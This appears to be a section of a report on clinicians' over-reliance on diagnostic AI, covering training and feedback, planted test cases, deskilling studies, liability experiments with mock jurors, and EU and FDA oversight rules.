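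| List of possible diagnoses | Failure to consider a diagnosis (untested) | Over-reliance on a wrong first suggestion |

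## Training clinicians and giving them feedback

Clinicians still have to learn when to trust a program's answers, however it presents them. People usually stop over-trusting something after they see it fail, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong "clear" result rarely finds out that it was wrong.

In the hypothetical screening service described earlier, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter four or five cancers that the program had not marked. She would learn promptly only about the ones she found herself, so she might think she had found them all. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* describes clinical audits as the main source of feedback in breast screening, but even a large audit provides little information about an individual radiologist.

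Seeing patients' outcomes may not be enough either. The doctors in Vinas's experiment learned immediately whether each patient had recovered, and still believed the AI's worthless labels. Useful feedback therefore has to show the AI's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct answer together.

### What general AI training achieves

A hospital doesn't need to collect its own cases to teach clinicians that AI makes mistakes. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students improved the most.

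The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are indirect evidence for this, because they measured how strong the influence was, not whether students thought it had helped.

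All of the students attended the lecture, so the exercise cannot show what effect it had. Qazi's first trial has the same limitation, because all of its doctors had taken a course on AI. Wrong advice still misled some of them, but untrained doctors might have done worse. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to take the course or not, give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and compare their harmful and helpful switches.

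General training may do little to help, because knowing that an AI makes mistakes does not tell a clinician which answers to doubt. In the first invented example, a program called 865 scans clear and was wrong about 10 of them. A radiologist who knows only this has to search all 865 scans equally hard or trust them all equally. If she also knows that 8 of the 10 errors were among the 65 scans of patients with previous lung surgery, she knows where extra time is most likely to help. The program's "clear" is wrong in 12% of those scans and in 0.25% of the other 800.

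In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 British mammogram readers, only one of whom had used AI before, watched a ten-minute video from the vendor. They then went through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer and where it was. Every reader had the training, so the study cannot show its effect. A hundred cases may also include few AI errors. If half of the women had cancer and the AI missed 15% of the cancers, readers would see seven or eight misses. The training cases came from a different screening centre, where the AI may have made different mistakes.

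### Test sets read with and without AI

The UK already tests its mammogram readers on cases with known answers. All of them must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues sets of 60 cases twice a year, with an unusually large share of difficult cancers (*Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023)). According to NHS England's *Breast Test and Training System (PERFORMS)* (2026), the scheme is meant to provide assurance that radiologists can detect the range of cancers they might meet.

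A similar set could measure reliance on AI. Each reader would read half of the cases with the AI and half without it, with the halves swapped for some readers. The organisers could then calculate switch rates for the group and show each reader the cancers she missed, what the AI had marked, and how colleagues had done on the same cases without the AI.

An ordinary set would contain too few AI errors to test whether readers notice them. If 20 of the 60 women in a set had cancer and the AI missed 15% of the cancers, it would miss only three. The organisers would have to choose more cases that the AI gets wrong, which they can find by running it on old sets. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a study that Lunit funded, ran an AI on all 600 cases from ten PERFORMS sets that people had read between 2012 and 2023.

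Even a set with 10 AI misses gives only a very rough estimate of how often one reader overlooks them. If she overlooks 5 of the 10, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The results are more reliable for a group, and an individual can still learn from reviewing the cases she missed.

Some evidence suggests that test sets change how people read. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set meant to reduce false alarms by showing readers features that do not need further tests. Of the 409 readers who took it, 317 also completed the regular rounds before and after, and their recall rate was significantly lower in the later round. Different cases in the two rounds could explain part of the fall. A lower recall rate is an improvement only if readers do not miss more cancers.

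The same kind of shift could make readers too suspicious of AI. If 20 of the AI's 60 answers in a test set are wrong, a reader may conclude that it is wrong a third of the time and reject correct answers back at work. So the feedback should state how often the AI makes each kind of error in ordinary use.

Test sets also measure how people read when they know they are being tested, which can differ greatly from how they read in their daily work. The best evidence for this comes from a study that hid test cases in ordinary work.

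### Planted cases in the normal worklist

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Nine months after the last case was added, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory, knowing it was a study.

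The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in routine work. False alarms were somewhat rarer in routine work (20% compared with 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the rarity of cancer in routine work, where it was present in about 1% of cases, compared with 50% in the laboratory. Other differences between the two settings may have contributed.

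The study is older than today's AI and did not test how readers respond to an AI's errors. But its method could be adapted for that purpose:

1. Choose past cases with a confirmed diagnosis, including some that the AI got wrong, and keep the AI's real output.
2. Give each case a fictitious name and number, with a matching age and history.
3. Add the cases to the worklist slowly enough that they remain rare.
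4. Block the report before it leaves the reading software.
5. Tell the radiologist immediately that the case was planted, and show her the correct answer.

The last step differs from what Evans and colleagues did. They told a radiologist that a case was planted only if she tried to file an abnormal report, so radiologists who called a cancer normal were not told at that point that they had missed it. This was enough to measure misses, but radiologists can learn from their misses only if someone points them out.

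Airports have used planted images in this way for years. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags, and security officers regularly receive feedback on whether they noticed these items. At many airports, EU rules require officers who find too few of them to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers at one European airport found 88% of the planted items.

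That figure may be too favorable, because some planted images look false, and an officer who learns to spot the flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 officers rated 600 planted images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of the images in which the software had added the item to loose objects in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a bag.

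A hospital can largely avoid this by using complete scans of past patients instead of adding a tumour to someone else's scan. This also keeps the exercise away from current patients' images. Radiologists might still recognise a planted case by an outdated scanner or an odd patient number.

The most serious risk is that a planted case reaches a real patient's record. A woman might then be called back for a cancer that someone else had, so the fictitious identity and the blocked report are essential. A radiologist might also assume that an alarming real scan is planted and treat it less seriously, so the hospital should never allow staff to skip a case because they suspect it is a test.

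The number of planted cases also affects trust. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year might normally see four or five cancers that the AI failed to mark. If the hospital planted one more each month, she would see 16 or 17. That is still only about one in 300 mammograms, but nearly three-quarters of the AI's misses would be planted. As with test sets, she needs to know the AI's real error rate so that she doesn't overestimate how often it fails.

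### A log of disagreements

Unlike planted cases, which show how clinicians handle known errors, a log of disagreements with the AI can reveal errors that nobody knew about. Pesapane, a radiologist, advises other radiologists to write one line every time they overrule the AI or change their own reading to match it. He argues that after a year the log will show where the program fails in their own department, which no published study can show. His advice is not based on a trial.

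Each line of the log should give the type of case, the radiologist's answer and the AI's, the reason for the final decision and, later, any test result that shows which answer was right. Without that result, the log records only what the radiologist believed, and a radiologist who wrongly dismisses many of the AI's marks will make the AI look inaccurate in the log.

The log also needs the total number of mammograms the AI marked in each group, because the number of dismissed marks alone can point to the wrong group as the main source of trouble. Suppose that in one year the AI marks 60 mammograms from women who have had breast surgery and 1,000 from other women, and a radiologist dismisses 54 of the marks in the first group and 300 in the second. She dismisses more marks in the second group, but her dismissal rate is 90% in the first and only 30% in the second. A hospital that automatically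 saves both answers for every case already has these totals.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests looking for such patterns across cases. In its example of AI for head CT scans, staff report discrepancies immediately, and someone also reviews many cases together for recurring errors, declining performance and time wasted on false alarms. The hospital can respond by changing the program, the training or the order in which people read.

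Like any review of disagreements, the log leaves out errors that the AI and the clinician share. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on shared errors, recommends that reviewers check cases with particular warning signs instead of a fixed percentage of all cases. These targeted checks should find more errors per hour, but they cannot replace a random audit.

### Reporting where the AI fails

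A department can use its audits, logs and test results to write clinicians a short report on the kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a report might contain. Eight French pathologists examined 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without an AI, in random order. Their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 83% to 89% with the AI.

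The AI missed the cancer in 6 of 39 slides. The pathologists also missed it in 19 of their 48 AI-assisted readings of those six slides, compared with 16 of 264 readings of the other 33. All six had an unusual feature, such as crushed tissue, a misleading angle of cut or a tumour beneath a normal surface. The AI had also given its answer for each one a low confidence score, which the less experienced pathologists apparently ignored. The pathologists did correct all three of the AI's false diagnoses of cancer.

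Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe the 19 errors as induced by the AI, but the same pathologist had found the cancer without it in only 5 of them. The slides were difficult for people too. Knowing where the AI fails is still useful in such cases, because a pathologist who knows its answer is unreliable for a badly cut slide can ask for another section or a second opinion.

A pattern based on six slides could be a coincidence, so a department should test it on new cases. It should also count how often the AI is right on similar slides, or the report may make clinicians distrust answers that are usually correct. Error rates based on few cases are also uncertain. If the AI missed 3 of 20 confirmed cancers in one kind of patient, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Hospitals that use the same version of a program could pool their cases to narrow that range.

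Such a report might also make clinicians less careful with the kinds of cases it does not mention. "No known problem" may mean that the AI is reliable on those cases or that nobody has checked, and the report should specify which. It should also give the AI program's version.

### Detection without AI after AI becomes routine

Feedback can improve a clinician's judgment of the AI, but she also needs to be able to find disease herself. In a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

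The best-known evidence of such a loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

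The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most, did not change per colonoscopy.

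The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

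The study's figures for colonoscopies with AI support this caution. A randomised trial of the same program had found that it raised detection by about a fifth. That would have raised the starting rate of 28.4% to about 34%, but the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. The endoscopists may have become less attentive in general, but busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas could also explain the drop.

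A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. In it, 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, without waiting for laboratory results. The table shows the detection rates in both studies.

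| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the only significant change was that less experienced endoscopists improved while they used the AI. The confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland, so their result offers limited reassurance. The AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced endoscopists while they used it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it.

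Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the AI by the time researchers tested them, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. A temporary drop in attention would explain both results and fit Osmani's idea of changed habits. If so, the danger would be greatest on days when a program that staff normally rely on is unavailable.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, followed endoscopists for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline, but any experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that colonoscopies without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it, and suggests that the AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. The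 study did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI may have been more likely to have cancer.

AI might even help beginners to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained without it, but the study included only six people. A drop in unaided detection is possible but not established, and nobody has shown that it would be permanent.

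### When the clinician is the only check

Some doctors think losing a skill may not matter. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. But techniques improved, and many of those complications no longer required open surgery.

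Surgeons could see whether that was true because a complication they cannot repair is obvious, but a missed diagnosis may not be. Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 ill patients and a radiologist finds 7 of those 10, so together they miss 3. If her skill declines and she finds only 4, they miss 6. If every patient later has a confirmatory test, the tests will reveal the extra misses, and some patients may still be treated in time. Her skill matters most where no such test follows, but there the department will see only that she disagrees with the AI less often and perhaps works faster.

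*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) proposes regular "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, then explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. The paper compares this to aviation, where the US regulator expects pilots to keep practising manual flying. The proposal is untested. Switching the AI off for real patients could deprive them of its help, so stored cases are a safer way to practise.

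The half of a test set that clinicians read without AI could serve this purpose. If a department repeated it every six months with cases of similar difficulty, a steady fall in the group's score would suggest that staff were losing the ability to find what the AI misses. A stable score would show that they still had the skill, but because people read more carefully in a test, only planted cases could show whether they used it in their daily work.

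## Assigning responsibility for the final diagnosis

A clinician who can still find what the AI misses must also be willing to overrule it, which depends partly on who takes the blame for mistakes. Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that an AI's mark on a scan is harmless. If she dismisses 100 such marks, about 5 of the patients will be ill, and their files will show that the AI was right and she was wrong. If she orders further tests for all of them, about 95 patients will be tested unnecessarily, but they are unlikely to sue her. She therefore has a reason to go along with the AI even when she thinks it is wrong.

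Blame can also lead clinicians to ignore an AI. A doctor who must answer for every error, including those the AI led her into, takes on the risk of its mistakes whenever she follows it. Unless she believes the AI is more accurate than she is, it is safer for her to rely on her own judgment, but her patients then lose the benefit of the AI's correct advice.

### A trial of four ways to assign responsibility

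Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether doctors diagnose differently depending on what they read about responsibility. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups, then excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96 (24 per group). Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases from China's medical licensing exam and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. Doctors could revise their answer only if the two diagnoses differed.

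One group read that the doctor was fully responsible for the outcome, and another read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such instructions.

| Group | Final diagnosis right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
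| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4 points |

The dynamic group's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The lower accuracy with shared responsibility could have been due to chance, but the wider confidence gap was not. Full responsibility made no measurable difference, although the trial was too small to rule out an effect of several points in either direction.

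The shared and dynamic groups did not differ significantly in initial accuracy or in how often they changed their answers, but the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher. The dynamic group was therefore probably better at choosing which answers to change. Liu and Wu suggest that doctors who shared responsibility left some of the checking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the doctors felt.

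Doctors in the dynamic group may not have known which of their answers were wrong, despite their small confidence gap. They were wrong in 28% of cases, so if the 4-point gap was calculated case by case, their confidence in their wrong answers must have averaged 14% or less. The gap is more likely the difference between each doctor's average confidence and the share of that doctor's answers that were right. A doctor who was 70% confident in every answer and right in seven out of ten would then have no gap, even with no idea which three answers to check.

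The reminders appeared only when doctor and AI disagreed, so nothing prompted a doctor who had made the same mistake as the AI to think again. Nobody in the trial faced a real lawsuit. The reminders may also have worked simply by prompting doctors to recheck, which researchers could test by giving another group the same prompts without any mention of responsibility.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

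Few court cases show how AI affects a doctor's liability, so researchers have studied mock jurors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November story for the news site Axios, describes experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. In one, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two fictional lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain and another who had missed a lung cancer that later killed the patient.

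The researchers randomly varied what people read about AI. The table combines the brain bleed results reported in Bettelheim's story and in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What the mock jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its negative answers have a stated error rate | About 33% |
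| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

Participants sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed about 17 percentage points more often when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed the bleed too, they sided against the radiologist about 6 points less often than when no AI was used, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer.

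Bernstein thinks the error rates helped because people otherwise assume that AI is always right. But to calculate how often the AI's negative answers are wrong for its own patients, a hospital has to check a random sample of those answers. Jurors could also misread the figure. In the first invented example, the program's "clear" answers were wrong only about 1% of the time, yet it missed one ill patient in ten. A juror who heard only the 1% figure might conclude that any tumour the program missed was almost impossible to see.

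Bernstein's team then tested whether jurors' judgments depend on when the radiologist reads the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI alert and missed a brain bleed. 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment without AI.

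Because the second reading changed the verdicts but not the diagnosis, it protected the radiologist without helping the patient. AJMC (2026), a health news site, also points out that it is unknown whether two readings would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too. Over-reliance is hardest to detect in those cases.

These experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the verdict. Every case also began with a missed disease that was later discovered. Patients do not sue over a missed disease that nobody discovers, and most do not sue over an unnecessary scan. Legal pressure therefore falls mainly on radiologists who dismiss an AI's alarm, because the alarm stays in the file. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this pressure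 causes patients discomfort and anxiety from extra tests.

Doctors may judge their colleagues in a similar way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated a US experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They added participants from Germany, where court-appointed medical experts largely decide malpractice cases. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor chose a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

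| Dose given, and the AI's advice | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

All three groups rated each dose higher when the AI had recommended it, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The largest difference was among the German doctors, who rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI recommended it. The experiment was about treatment, so it is only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

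Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could increase over-reliance if they protected doctors who followed wrong AI advice but not those who overruled correct advice.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. The original Act put medical devices in Annex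 I, so the later date probably applies to most diagnostic AI.

Even when no test can confirm a diagnosis, a vendor could make clinicians aware of automation bias, perhaps with a training session and an on-screen warning. But awareness may not change much, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in Qazi's first trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and context that contribute to the bias. For example, a vendor cannot control how many scans a hospital expects a radiologist to read in an hour.

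It is harder to show that clinicians can oversee a program effectively. Traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to this, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). On cases with confirmed diagnoses, a vendor could measure how often clinicians switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer. When expert opinion is the only reference, the same test would show whether clinicians correct the AI when it disagrees with the experts, but not whether they correct it when the AI and the experts are both wrong.

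### The US test of independent review

In the US, clinician review helps determine whether the FDA regulates a program. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The FDA explains how it applies the law in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

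According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that turns a radiologist's description of the findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis. But software that analyses medical images, for example to find the abnormalities itself, is a medical device, however well it explains its results.

To pass the review test, a developer should describe the program's method, data and validation results in plain language, and the program should flag missing or unusual patient information. A developer can do all this even when no test can confirm the diagnosis, because the review test concerns whether a doctor can see the reasons for an answer, not whether the answer is right. The validation results might show only that the program agrees with experts. Seeing the reasons may not help a doctor reject a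 wrong answer, since step-by-step reasoning did not help Spitzer's radiologists do so.

The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, arguing that clinicians would not have time to review its reasoning and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the agency cites only a 2004 aeronautics article to support its concern about automation bias. Experiments such as Dratsch's now provide clinical evidence of the bias, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach's pathologists made larger errors under a time limit but did not make harmful switches more often.

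### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026. In August the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and creates no requirements for companies. The comment period closed on 19 October, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

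The paper proposes rating the risk of each function on two scales. Lenz explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that one scale runs from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a phrase such as "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily make an output less directive.

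A company could place a program on both scales without knowing how often the program is wrong. On the first scale, a clinician's supervision counts as reducing risk, but it does so only if the clinician catches errors. A draft report that omits a tumour might count as only giving information, even though a radiologist who trusts it may not look for the tumour. The FDA recognises part of this problem. According to the law firm WSGR, the paper notes that a measurement can carry significant risk if users cannot independently assess whether it is correct, and that the risk may differ between specialists and generalists.

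Before releasing a device, companies would assess its competence in two steps, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. They would first run standard tests, which could cover how well the device conveys uncertainty and whether its communication encourages automation bias. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas these tests could cover. Companies would then check the device in realistic conditions, using methods from a review of old cases to a clinical trial.

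DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the paper's suggestion that companies could compare a device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". Without a confirmatory test, there may be no better option, but a device that shared the panel's mistakes would score well. The paper also suggests evaluating the clinician and the device as a team. Including known AI errors in this evaluation would let companies measure how often clinicians switch from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one before the device is sold.

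After release, companies could repeat the standard tests, watch for declining performance and have independent clinicians review samples of real cases. Repeated tests would show whether the program had changed, but not whether clinicians had begun to check it less. The reviews could show this even without a confirmatory test, if the reviewers read the scans without seeing the AI's answer and included cases that everyone had called normal.

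The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency has not decided how manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians would divide the work. The trade is riskiest for diagnoses that no later test will confirm, because ordinary monitoring would not reveal the errors that clinicians and the AI share.

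### The case for and against relying on clinician review

A clinician often knows things that the AI does not, such as what the patient said or how an earlier illness developed. Clinicians also reject much of the wrong advice they receive, as the endoscopists in Roser's study did. In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers without a measurable rise in interval cancers. Where no test can settle a diagnosis, a person's independent reading may be the only check on it.

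The case against holding the clinician responsible is that review works worst on the errors that are hardest to discover. Readers in Taib's study, for example, overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked more often than they did when reading without it. Fear of a lawsuit also gives clinicians a reason to accept alarms they doubt. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. Yet vendors and hospitals choose the program's threshold, how it displays answers and how much time is available for each case. If they can treat the clinician's signature as the safeguard, they have less reason to improve these.

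Clinician review is a reasonable safeguard against an AI's false alarms but a much weaker one against its omissions. How far a hospital can rely on this review depends on the share of known AI errors that its clinicians correct. An individual clinician sees too few of these errors to estimate that share, so the hospital and the vendor should be responsible for measuring it.
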